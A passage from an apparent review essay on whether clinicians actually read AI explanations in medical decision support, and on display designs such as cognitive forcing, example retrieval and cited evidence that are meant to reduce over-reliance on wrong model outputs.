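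We can't tell from these experiments how often clinicians would leave an explanation unread at work. The explanations appeared on the screen automatically, and Kayser and colleagues also had participants rate how useful each one was and doubled the pay of the top fifth of performers. Their participants spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray with no explanation and 42.8 seconds on one with a written explanation. The extra time is enough to read a sentence or two, but a doctor on a night shift might not take it.

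The eye-tracking experiment at Imperial College London came closer to measuring reading, but nothing in its explanations could have exposed the unsafe advice.

### Explanations that did expose errors

A poor explanation can help clinicians catch a model's error. In one of Kayser and colleagues' examples, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and gave explanations that the radiologists had rated poorly. Participants who saw these explanations were more likely to reject the suggestion than those who saw the suggestion alone.

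Participants also became less accurate when the AI correctly identified aspiration, in which food or fluid enters the lungs, but explained it badly. An explanation helps if its quality matches that of the advice. When it did, participants who saw both text and a saliency map were 6.3% more accurate than those who saw no explanation. But a clinician can't know in advance whether the two match, and across all the X-rays the benefits and harms roughly cancelled out.

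*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about an AI that assigns a stage to a cancer from scans. The radiologists said one explanation let them verify individual lesions, so they could catch a mistake about a particular spot on the scan. It didn't help them evaluate how the AI had got from the lesions to the stage. Their confidence in the AI appropriately fell when an explanation exposed an error.

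*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found similarly mixed results in 13 studies that measured how explanations affected the performance of clinicians working with AI. Performance improved in five studies, didn't change in six and got worse in two. These totals combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so an improvement may only mean that clinicians accepted more of the advice from a mostly accurate model. The review does mention studies in which clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing explanations for its incorrect advice.

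### Why heatmaps are a weak test of readable models

These results are mostly about post-hoc explanations and should not be applied directly to transparent models. If a model underestimates the likelihood of pneumonia in some group of patients, its heatmap might highlight the right part of the lung even when its answer is wrong. A doctor could read the heatmap carefully and have no way of spotting the bias.

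In a point score, the same bias could appear as a term that lowers the risk for that group. A doctor could see that term and object to it, as with the finding that asthma seemed to protect people with pneumonia. So even though heatmaps didn't protect clinicians from a biased model's errors, that doesn't show that a readable model would fail too.

There is less evidence on readable models, and it doesn't clearly show that they help. The apartment experiments found that seeing a model's workings made people worse at catching its errors, but the participants were laypeople. Neither the Pavia study nor the Münster study compared doctors who saw a model's workings with doctors who didn't.

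A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give clinicians a short point score that contains a faulty term, or a patient whose record contains a faulty reading, and show a random half of them how the score was calculated. Each clinician would make their own estimate before seeing the score and answer a few questions about it afterwards. The answers would distinguish clinicians who never read the faulty term from those who read it and believed it.

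Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caught the apartment model's error themselves by reading its weights. They report that they could easily see the regression would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartments that fooled their participants. They say such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. They were looking for a flaw in the model and were not pricing apartments.

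## Why do clinicians who ask for explanations leave them unread?

When researchers ask, most clinicians say they want to know how a model reached its output. But at work they usually have more pressing concerns, such as which patient to see next or whether to start antibiotics. They may be neglecting something they need, or they may have good reasons for wanting an explanation and then not reading it.

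### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians have asked for explanations since the days of expert systems. In a survey published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe found that physicians considered the ability to explain its advice the most important feature of a computer consultation system. In the American Medical Association's survey published in 2025, 78% of physicians rated clear explanations useful. Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians, who all thought it essential to know what was driving a prediction before deciding whether to order tests, return to the bedside or treat. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), 45 of the 57 clinicians surveyed in Atlanta, mostly from emergency and intensive care, agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust.

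Asking clinicians whether explanations are useful doesn't require them to give up any time to read one. A doctor can truthfully answer yes and still not spend thirty seconds reading an explanation during a night shift.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, also measured whether explanations changed what clinicians thought. They showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a neural network had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care. Participants ranked the five measurements they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw three explanations, one at a time, and could revise the ranking after each. The explanations were a feature attribution, a rule, and a counterfactual, which shows how the patient's measurements would have to differ for the prediction to change.

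Participants said that all three kinds of explanation increased their trust and understanding. But after each explanation, they changed an average of only 0.68 places in their rankings. That number may be low because the table they saw first listed only the 13 measurements that appeared in the explanations, out of the 55 the model used, so they already had a shortlist. Participants might also have made some of the changes without an explanation, since nobody ranked the measurements twice without seeing one in between. Thirty of the 39 participants preferred an attribution that listed only the top few features.

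Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, recorded what healthcare staff wanted from a model and what happened when they got it. The model, CORONET, helps staff decide whether to admit cancer patients who have Covid-19. It is a random forest, so its explanations are post-hoc. Twenty-three doctors, nurses and other staff each made decisions for ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw a recommendation and a risk score. For the last five, they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones.

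Beforehand, 21 of the 23 said that explanations of individual recommendations were important, but the explanations made no significant difference to their satisfaction, trust or understanding. About a quarter found the tool more helpful for making safe decisions once it included explanations, and the same number found it less helpful. Trouble following the chart doesn't fully explain these results, since 18 of them found it easy to interpret.

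*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest account of explanations going unused in a working hospital. The study interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who had used TREWS, a machine-learning alert for sepsis, for at least six months. To respond to an alert, a clinician opened a page that listed the patient's measurements and starred those that mattered most to the prediction. In a follow-up at five hospitals, clinicians entered a response on this page for 89% of alerts, so a clinician usually had the stars on screen. But the interviewees did not think that understanding the system's logic for a particular patient would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore which features mattered. Several wrongly believed that TREWS checked measurements against fixed thresholds.

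The clinicians who ask for explanations in surveys are mostly not the ones reported to leave them unread. Some of the gap may therefore be a difference between volunteers who are interested in AI and colleagues who are not.

### Too much trust or too little interest

Clinicians may skip an explanation because they assume the output is right. Wysocki and colleagues included two patients whom CORONET wrongly recommended sending home. The model assesses only the severity of Covid-19, but both patients needed admission because of their recent cancer treatment. Fifteen of the 23 participants sent the first patient home after seeing the score alone, and 11 sent the second home after seeing the score with an explanation. Participants made more mistakes on these two patients than on any of the other eight.

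Wysocki and colleagues attribute the mistakes to over-reliance, but nobody assessed the patients without CORONET. A complication unrelated to Covid-19 may be easy to miss in a questionnaire about Covid-19. The drop from 15 to 11 also isn't good evidence that the explanation helped, because the two patients had different problems.

In interviews and surveys, clinicians don't sound especially trusting of AI. In Atlanta, 79% of those asked saw over-reliance on it as a risk to patients. Three-quarters would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill one. These answers are weaker evidence than behaviour would be, since people who trust a system too much are unlikely to know it.

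Other clinicians may leave an explanation unread because they don't care much about the output. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 17 clinicians at two American hospitals that used a system called CONCERN. Nurses tend to write more notes and record vital signs more often when they are worried about a patient, and CONCERN uses such patterns in their documentation to predict whether the patient will deteriorate. Clinicians see a green, yellow or red circle beside the patient's name and can click it to open a dashboard that shows how much each of five kinds of information contributed to the prediction.

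A physician and a nurse who used CONCERN did not rely on its coloured circle to make decisions, so they did not need to know much about where the colour came from. The physician called the system "an extra data point" and for that reason was not very worried about how it worked. The nurse had sometimes expected a patient's circle to be red when it was another colour, but this happened too rarely for her to dismiss the system.

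Clinicians who are indifferent to the system and clinicians who trust it too much would both leave the dashboard closed. Researchers could tell them apart by asking clinicians to record their own assessment before seeing the colour. Only those who trust the system too much would then change their assessment to match it.

A few of the people Schwartz and colleagues interviewed may not have known what the dashboard contained. One physician wanted to discuss why a patient's colour had changed, and thought there was "a way to review" what had gone into it. A nurse said she didn't know how the system calculated its colours. The information was one click away, but the hospitals had introduced CONCERN during the pandemic, when there was little chance to train people in person. If this is the problem, a short demonstration should increase how often people open the dashboard, though it would do little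 for someone who knows what is there and doesn't need it.

The interviewees also knew that the interviewer worked with the CONCERN team, so they may have exaggerated their interest in the explanations out of politeness. If so, the indifference they admitted is more convincing.

### Too little time or nothing new to read

Clinicians often blame lack of time. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight Dutch clinicians about model cards and similar documents. They wanted information about the model to be available whenever they used it, but many said that they or their colleagues would not have time to read the information. They also expected people to skip or forget disclaimers. Of the 26 clinicians Mingels invited, eight declined because they had no time.

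Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because participants also hurried through CORONET's questionnaire, which had no time limit. It should have taken about 30 minutes, but half of them finished within 16, and nine of the 23 spent less than six minutes in total deciding about all ten patients.

Comparing day and night shifts would help separate time pressure from indifference. Many of the clinicians who used CONCERN said they would probably rely on such a system more at night, when they look after more patients and know them less well. They should therefore open the dashboard more often at night if indifference keeps it closed during the day, but less often if the problem is lack of time. Hospitals could check this in their usage records if the records include how many patients each clinician was covering.

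An explanation may also contain only what the clinician already knows. The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed did not want intensive care software to show them things that were obvious from the patient's reason for admission. They saw little value in knowing that age had raised a patient's risk if they would treat a patient of any age the same way.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, describe a similar problem with Sepsis Watch, a black-box model at Duke University Hospital. Specialist nurses monitored its predictions and telephoned emergency physicians about patients at high risk. One physician had noticed that she could expect a call an hour after she ordered blood cultures, which test for infection in the blood. The system gave no explanations. If it had, "blood cultures ordered" might have been near the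 top of the list of reasons, and she would have learned that the prediction reflected her own suspicion. Another physician complained that the calls interrupted work and were even less helpful when they contained no new information.

Sometimes an explanation gives clinicians new information, but not the information they need. CORONET's chart showed how much each feature had contributed to the Covid-19 score. To avoid sending the two patients home, participants needed to realise that the model didn't consider complications of cancer treatment, which is hard to tell from a chart of the features it does use. Thirteen of the 23 said the explanations made no difference to their understanding of when and why the model was wrong, and four said they understood this less well than before.

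Many clinicians who used CONCERN wanted to know which single measurement had turned a patient yellow, although the prediction usually had no single cause. Nurses wondered whether they were documenting care correctly for the system, which they couldn't learn from a ranking of five kinds of information. Some had started to change what they recorded so that the colour would match their concern.

Researchers could test whether the content is the problem by keeping an explanation's length and position the same and varying only whether it includes something the clinician has not yet seen. Clinicians should look more often if they come to expect new information, but the change should make little difference if the problem is lack of time.

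### Trust that comes from elsewhere

People who already have grounds for trusting a system may feel no need to read its explanations. The clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it, and learning how researchers had tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and validate it, and whether those patients resembled his own. He could find that information in a model card, but not in the starred measurements.

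The Sepsis Watch nurses also came to trust their system without explanations. They saw it identify patients who later turned out to have sepsis, and the implementation team gave them figures on its success. The emergency physicians didn't get this feedback and trusted the system less. Several asked to see the cases they had missed and the model had caught.

But Sepsis Watch didn't show that explanations were unnecessary. Some physicians still asked why a patient who looked well was at high risk, and the nurses couldn't tell them. The nurses read the patient's record before calling, and some began the call with what they had found. The physicians therefore got a nurse's account of the patient along with the prediction, which may have met some of the need for an explanation.

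Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They conclude that explanations help establish trust at first and matter less as people gain experience with a tool. Six gave more weight to accurate predictions than to accurate explanations. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor, and then work out for herself what was wrong with the patient. However, Rahman and colleagues showed the clinicians a prototype and interviewed each of them once. The clinicians expect explanations to matter less over time, but nobody has yet observed this in the group.

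If clinicians need explanations less as they gain experience with a model, usage records should show that they open them often in the first weeks and less often later. They should open them more often again when the hospital installs a new model or after a prediction has gone badly wrong. Clinicians who trusted the system regardless of its performance would have no reason to do so.

A track record is also less reliable than it sounds. The clinicians who used CONCERN mostly judged its accuracy by whether the colour matched their own impression of the patient. A clinician who does this could come to trust a system because its output matched their impression when both were wrong.

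Finally, clinicians may value having an explanation available even if they never read it. Most people don't read the safety certificate in a lift, but they might be uneasy if there wasn't one. A senior clinician in Tonekaboni and colleagues' study said that when something is on a computer, people assume that "somebody had already figured it out". An explanation on the screen could strengthen that assumption. It could also reassure a doctor that she can justify her decision if a colleague or a patient's family later challenges it.

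A desire for reassurance would explain why the Dutch clinicians wanted information always available even though they doubted that anyone would read it. Clinicians could want this reassurance and still have any of the other reasons for leaving an explanation unread, so its role is hard to isolate. The best test would be to remove the explanation for a random half of the clinicians who never open it. If its presence reassures them, they should notice and trust the system less. None of these studies tried this. The reassurance would be worth little unless somebody had checked the model.

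### What reading is worth

Most of these reasons amount to a judgement that reading the explanation isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. They tested this in five experiments in which 731 members of the public solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

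When the mazes were easy, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. Explanations reduced this over-reliance on hard mazes, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it further. In another experiment, people accepted the AI's wrong answers less often when they earned more money for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations often failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier research because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task unaided.

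A simple formula expresses the same idea for a clinician. Reading an explanation pays when

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that reading leads her to correct an error she would otherwise have missed, L is the loss she avoids by correcting it, and c is the cost of reading. To compare L with c, both need the same unit. Here it is minutes of a clinician's time, and all the numbers are invented.

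Suppose that a routine output has a 10% chance of being wrong, that a clinician who reads the explanation would correct 5% of such errors, and that each correction saves 60 minutes of unnecessary work. Reading then saves an expected 0.10 × 0.05 × 60 = 0.3 minutes, so it isn't worthwhile if it takes half a minute. An output that surprises the clinician is more likely to be wrong, say 30%, and because she has a specific doubt to investigate, suppose she corrects 20% of errors by reading. The expected saving is then 0.30 × 0.20 × 60 = 3.6 minutes, about seven times as long as the reading takes. This fits Gregor and Benbasat's conclusion that people consult explanations when they notice an anomaly.

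Reading can also do harm, because an odd-looking explanation may lead a clinician to reject an output that was correct. If f is the chance of this happening when the output is right, and the mistake also costs L, the condition becomes

q × d × L − (1 − q) × f × L > c

| | Routine output | Surprising output |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the output is wrong (q) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Chance that reading corrects an error (d) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
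| Chance that reading spoils a correct output (f) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Gain from corrected errors | 0.30 minutes | 3.60 minutes |
| Loss from spoiled correct outputs | 0.54 minutes | 2.10 minutes |
| Net gain, before the cost of reading | −0.24 minutes | 1.50 minutes |

For the routine output, reading the explanation would now do more harm than good even if it took no time. For the surprising output, reading it is still worth half a minute, but would not be if f rose above about 7%.

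Some errors do far more harm than the loss of an hour. If the output concerns sepsis, a mistake could kill the patient, and L would be so large that half a minute of reading hardly matters. Lack of time would then be hard to defend as a reason for leaving the explanation unread. Reading would be worthwhile if it corrected more errors than it caused, which requires d to be more than (1 − q)/q times as large as f. When 10% of outputs are wrong, reading must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. The explanations in the last section rarely came close to that, and some made people more likely to accept wrong outputs, which would make d negative.

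TREWS shows why d matters even when a system is often wrong. Clinicians confirmed sepsis for only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so q was about 0.62 on this measure. With L at 60 minutes and c at half a minute, and ignoring f, reading would be worth the time if it corrected just one in 75 of the false alarms that clinicians would otherwise have missed. That may be harder than it sounds, because clinicians had to examine the patient anyway before confirming or dismissing an alert, and the developers had delayed the alerts until there were signs of illness to check. The examination probably exposed most of the false alarms, leaving few for clinicians to catch by reading the starred measurements.

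The formula also helps show how the possible reasons differ. A clinician who trusts the model too much underestimates q, but one who has watched it perform well for a year may estimate q roughly correctly. Explanations that repeat what she knows make d small, and a heavy workload raises c. If the output is one of many data points, L is small because an error in it would hardly affect her decision. The formula doesn't cover reassurance, which she gets without reading the explanation.

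So over-trust is compatible with a sensible use of time. A doctor might correctly weigh the time an explanation takes against its expected benefit and still make a bad choice, because she thinks 2% of outputs are wrong when the true figure is 20%. Her estimate of d may also be wrong, since she can only have learned it from explanations she has read. If the first dozen were no use, she may stop before reaching one that would have helped.

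This account can be made to fit any behaviour after the event, because whenever a clinician ignores an explanation, somebody can say that d must have been low. To test it, researchers have to change one quantity and see whether reading changes, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with difficulty and payment. Their results may not carry over well to medicine, because their participants could check the AI's answer by tracing a route through a maze, while a doctor can study every term in a sepsis score and still not know whether the patient has sepsis.

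### Who gains from reading

If reading an explanation is worthwhile mainly when the output is surprising or the decision is difficult, some people and cases should benefit more than others. Wysocki and colleagues found some signs of this. When recommendations came with explanations, participants took a median of 38 seconds if they agreed and 84 seconds if they disagreed. Without explanations, the medians were 48 and 61 seconds.

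These times suggest that people spent little time on explanations for recommendations they already agreed with, and may have studied the others. But the times cover the whole decision, so they don't show how long anyone spent on the explanation. Everyone also saw the explained cases last, when they were more practised and perhaps less patient. The increase from 61 to 84 seconds could also be due to chance (p = 0.17). Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias, because a clinician who agrees with the model may take the explanation as further support and stop thinking sooner.

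The largest improvement on any question was in how much CORONET helped when participants felt unsure, which is where the cost-benefit account predicts an improvement. Twelve of the 23 participants said that it helped them more in these cases when it came with explanations, and five said it helped them less. The result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and it measures how much help people felt they got.

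There is less evidence that explanations help inexperienced staff in particular, although Wysocki and colleagues list this among their main findings. Participants who knew less about managing Covid-19 found CORONET more helpful (a correlation of −0.48 between knowledge and helpfulness), but they rated it before seeing any explanations, so this shows that they valued the recommendation. On the explanations themselves, the paper mentions that three of the 12 people who felt more helped in uncertain cases had rated their own knowledge at 2 out of 7.

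Experienced clinicians often say that explanations are for their juniors. A senior nurse told Rahman and colleagues that staff who are still learning need them more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that senior clinicians would look at an explanation mainly when an output differed from what they expected. The emergency physicians at Duke likewise thought Sepsis Watch would be more useful to residents, or to hospitals with a poor record of treating sepsis, than to themselves.

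Junior clinicians may have the most to learn from explanations, but it is less certain that reading them protects juniors the most. Juniors miss more errors unaided, so explanations could help them catch more, but they also know less medicine, which makes it harder for them to recognise a wrong explanation. A resident who reads that CORONET recommended discharge because of good oxygen levels may learn something true about Covid-19 and still send home a patient with a dangerous complication of chemotherapy.

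## Can explanations be presented so that clinicians use them?

Clinicians may skip an explanation because the display is cluttered, slow or hard to check. If so, a better design should help. Some designers have made people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. Others have replaced the explanation of the model with evidence that clinicians can check, or involved clinicians in the design from the start. Most of these projects mainly measured whether users liked the result.

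### Making people decide first

Cognitive forcing means designing a display so that people have to think at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained each one by estimating the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

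The ordinary displays showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs. In the first, participants made their own choice and could then revise it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, participants with the ordinary displays followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing design. The forcing design raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. The share was 49% among people with no AI, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong.

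Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. They chose correctly 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing would increase the total number of correct answers only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five. This is a rough estimate, and the five-point drop may be partly due to chance. A hospital might accept the drop if following a wrong suggestion could kill someone and rejecting a right one would only cause a delay.

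The results also pool the three designs, so they don't show that deciding first is what helped. There is some separate evidence that it helps from the apartment-price experiments, where seeing the model's weights stopped doing harm when participants made their own estimate first.

Asking clinicians to think about whether the AI is right may not be enough to improve their diagnoses. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, 20 physicians in Japan each diagnosed 20 cases, and half of them also had to judge whether to trust the AI. Those ten got 41.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 46% for the others. The confidence interval for the difference runs from an improvement of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13, so a large benefit is unlikely. Their judgements about trust were correct only 61.5% of the time, which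 may explain why making them brought no clear benefit.

### Giving clinicians something to check

A pause is more useful if the clinician has something to check. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) built *VBridge* with clinicians at a Chinese children's hospital to connect predictions of complications after heart surgery to the patient's own records. The screen lists the inputs that contributed most to the prediction according to SHAP, grouped under headings such as "in-surgery", and shows the normal range for each among similar patients. Lines connect each input to the measurements it came from, and a clinician can click to highlight the part of a pulse or lactate curve that most influenced the model.

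This would have helped the doctor with the faulty lactate sample if the fault had left a trace in the records. While developing VBridge, the team found what looked like a cardiac arrest and traced it to a faulty sensor. A SHAP chart alone would have shown only an alarming pulse feature with a large contribution. But VBridge doesn't detect such faults, so the clinician still has to recognise them.

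In one of the two case studies, a clinician used VBridge to investigate an infant's rising lactate. He had suspected that the heart-lung machine caused it, but the curves showed that the rise began too early for that. He then noticed a sudden drop in pulse at about the right time, to which the model had given little weight.

The other case is harder to interpret. A physician with 20 years' experience looked through an 11-month-old's records and thought lung complications unlikely, but the model predicted a high risk. The explanation drew her attention to two blood measurements, one of which she had never used for this purpose, and she came to agree with the prediction. Cheng and colleagues present this as a success, but they don't report whether the child developed complications, so we can't tell whether VBridge corrected an oversight or led an experienced doctor to abandon a sound judgement.

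The four clinicians who evaluated the finished system had all helped develop it. They praised it, and one thought it could reduce her risk of making mistakes. Nobody compared their decisions with and without it.

Radiologists can make a similar check by comparing images. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays that other physicians had confirmed as examples of it. The clinician then judges whether the new X-ray resembles them, which requires no explanation of how the model works.

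The researchers tested the design on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, some without AI, some with the AI's diagnosis alone, some with an optional saliency map and some with the four examples. The AI diagnosed two-thirds of the X-rays correctly.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| With saliency map | 65% | 25% |
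| With four examples | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, accuracy was highest with examples, but the five-point advantage over the diagnosis alone could easily be chance, because each figure in that column has a margin of error of about 12 points. Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with examples, but that covers only the X-rays the AI got right. Across all the X-rays, accuracy works out at about 55% with examples and 52% with the diagnosis alone.

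When the AI was wrong, the examples made no difference. This may be partly because the design retrieves examples only of the AI's diagnosis. If the AI mistakes one condition for another, the physician sees four convincing pictures of the wrong condition. Showing examples of the two or three most likely diagnoses side by side would better test whether examples help.

The paper also emphasises that the examples helped unsure physicians. About 30% of low-confidence answers were right with examples, compared with 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with saliency maps. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display. If the examples changed their confidence, the low-confidence answers would come from different physicians and X-rays under each display, and the percentages would not be comparable.

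### Published evidence and visible reasoning

When doctors explain their advice to each other, they often cite a study and rarely describe how their minds work. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*, copied this practice. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to find published evidence for each of an AI's suggestions. According to *When do doctors trust the AI's recommendation* (2023), the screen lists the patient's history and test results, then the AI's diagnosis and suggested treatment, then relevant studies with a short summary of each. Doctors found the evidence easy to follow and preferred it to an explanation of the AI's inner workings.

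A study gives a doctor reasons for a treatment that don't depend on the model, but it may not apply to the patient. If software suggests treating sepsis because of a faulty lactate result, an excellent trial of sepsis treatment will support the suggestion without exposing the mistake. Software that looks only for supporting evidence also presents a one-sided case for the model's answer. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians mostly gave up correct answers when they thought a source backed the AI.

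Citations may also reassure people who never open them. In focus groups in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, participants considered OpenEvidence trustworthy because it provides citations, and believed that, unlike other generative tools, it doesn't invent things. They compared using it to consulting an informed colleague. These are opinions about the tool, and nobody counted how many citations the participants had read.

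Newer language models can also display the steps they take. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that can search the literature and use clinical calculators as it works. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heartbeat. The model first considered adenosine, the standard drug, then searched for its safety in asthma, found a guideline warning against it and chose verapamil. A physician could see the search and check the guideline.

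Three physicians reviewed 315 cases and compared the model's reasoning with and without tools. They preferred the reasoning with tools in 84% of cases. Their preference was weaker for final answers. They ranked the version with tools first in 49% of cases, the version without tools in 32%, and an older model in 19%.

This is good evidence that the three physicians liked the version with tools, but little evidence that visible steps improve decisions, because the physicians treated no patients and made no diagnoses of their own. No one saw the tool-using model's answers with the steps hidden, so the physicians may have preferred this version as much for better reasoning as for its visible steps.

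Yan and colleagues also report that physicians still over-relied on wrong answers. They counted a physician as over-relying whenever he or she ranked a wrong answer first. But physicians had to rank all three answers, so if all three were wrong, even a physician who would have rejected them all would count as over-relying. Letting physicians reject all three would have avoided this problem.

### Designing with clinicians from the start

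Clinicians who help design a tool may ask for something other than an explanation. In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021), ten primary care clinicians tried an early version of a tool for choosing antidepressants. It predicted whether a patient would stop treatment early and showed a chart of the features behind the prediction. The clinicians thought the chart unnecessary, and one said the features "just feel a little random". They had no time during a short appointment to decide whether to trust each prediction. They wanted to decide once whether to trust the tool, based on clinical trials and colleagues' experience. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of an AI tool for chest X-rays, doctors likewise asked for the tool's sensitivity and specificity.

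The team replaced the chart with a link to information on how they had validated the model. They also added suggested next steps for patients at high risk of stopping treatment, such as an earlier follow-up appointment. Eight clinicians tried the new version, including four from the first round. The tool gave a high risk for a middle-aged patient who seemed healthy apart from her depression, and the clinicians wanted to know why. The old chart might have given them a clue, but they were asking about causes, and the chart only listed correlated features.

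Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations should be available on demand and focus on how a recommendation differs from standard guidelines. This proposal came from the second round of interviews, so the clinicians interviewed had not tried it.

Intensive care clinicians did want an explanation of each prediction. Barda (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of User-Centered Explanations for Machine Learning Model Predictions*, held focus groups about a model that predicts whether a child will die in hospital. Participants wanted the risk as a percentage, related features grouped together and easy access to the original measurements. Nurses mostly wanted to see how the risk was changing, so Barda designed the final display for physicians. It showed the child's risk beside the average, with a SHAP chart, a table of values and graphs of test results.

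Fifteen doctors then reviewed six cases each and decided whether the child needed to be seen urgently. They had no model for two cases, saw a prediction with a list of the model's inputs for two, and saw the full explanation for the other two. Afterwards, 93% thought a system with the explanation would be useful in their job, compared with 33% for the version without it. The list of inputs may have made the explanation look good by comparison, since one doctor complained of "simply drowning in the computer's output".

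The doctors made the right decision in 69% of cases with no model, 73% with the prediction and 87% with the explanation. This is one of the more promising results for explanations, but the last two figures differ by only four decisions out of 30. Barda found no significant effect and calculated that the study was too small to detect any but a very large one. A trial with several times as many doctors would be worth running.

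Clinicians' complaints don't always lead to a tested improvement. In *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (2023), Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues returned to the heart attack predictor from their earlier experiment. The study had 41 participants, probably including some from the earlier paper, since the same participant's comment appears in both. The median weight of advice was 0.33 with the explanation and 0.12 without. Participants complained of too much information and confusing diagnostic codes.

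The redesigned screen first shows only the patient's risk. A doctor can click once for basic details, again for a one-sentence explanation, and a third time for the diagnoses behind it. Ten members of the project team judged this version clearer. No clinicians tested it, and they could easily end up reading the explanation less often, because it used to appear automatically and now takes two clicks to reach.

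Involving clinicians also doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation* reviewed 24 articles on AI tools that clinicians had helped develop or assess. Only seven made trust a main measure, and five reported no validation of the tool.

### What the designs achieved and what they cost

| Design | Strongest result | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Laypeople accepted fewer of the AI's errors | Better decisions when the AI was wrong, no gain overall |
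| 2-factor retrieval | Physicians 5 points more accurate when the AI was right | Decisions, but possibly chance |
| Barda's intensive care display | 87% of decisions right, against 73% | Decisions, but possibly chance |
| VBridge | Praise from four clinicians | Opinion |
| Published evidence | Doctors preferred it to the model's workings | Opinion |
| Visible tool use | Three physicians preferred it in 84% of cases | Opinion |
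| Jacobs and colleagues' redesign | Clinicians liked the suggested next steps | Opinion |

None of these results shows that people read more. The best sign that a design can make people look more carefully is still the "View evidence" card in Han and colleagues' X-ray experiment, although participants who had the card rejected wrong advice only slightly more often.

Forcing has the strongest evidence of improving decisions when the AI is wrong, but people dislike it. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This is unsurprising, since people generally prefer to avoid mental effort, according to a review of more than 100 studies described in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's suggestions is harder when you think*. Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. If clinicians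 respond the same way, forcing will be least helpful to those most inclined to accept the AI's answer without thinking.

A clinician who had to wait 30 seconds for each of 40 predictions in a shift would lose 20 minutes. In Barda's study, doctors spent an average of 8.8 minutes on a case with the explanation and 7.7 minutes with the prediction alone, although that difference could be due to chance.

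One way to reduce interruptions and reading time would be to show explanations only when they are most likely to help. Clinicians could record a quick judgement first, and the software could display an explanation only when the model's prediction differed from theirs. They would then have nothing extra to read for most routine predictions. But they would also see no explanation when they and the model had made the same mistake.

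## Does the case for interpretable models in medicine depend on clinicians reading them?

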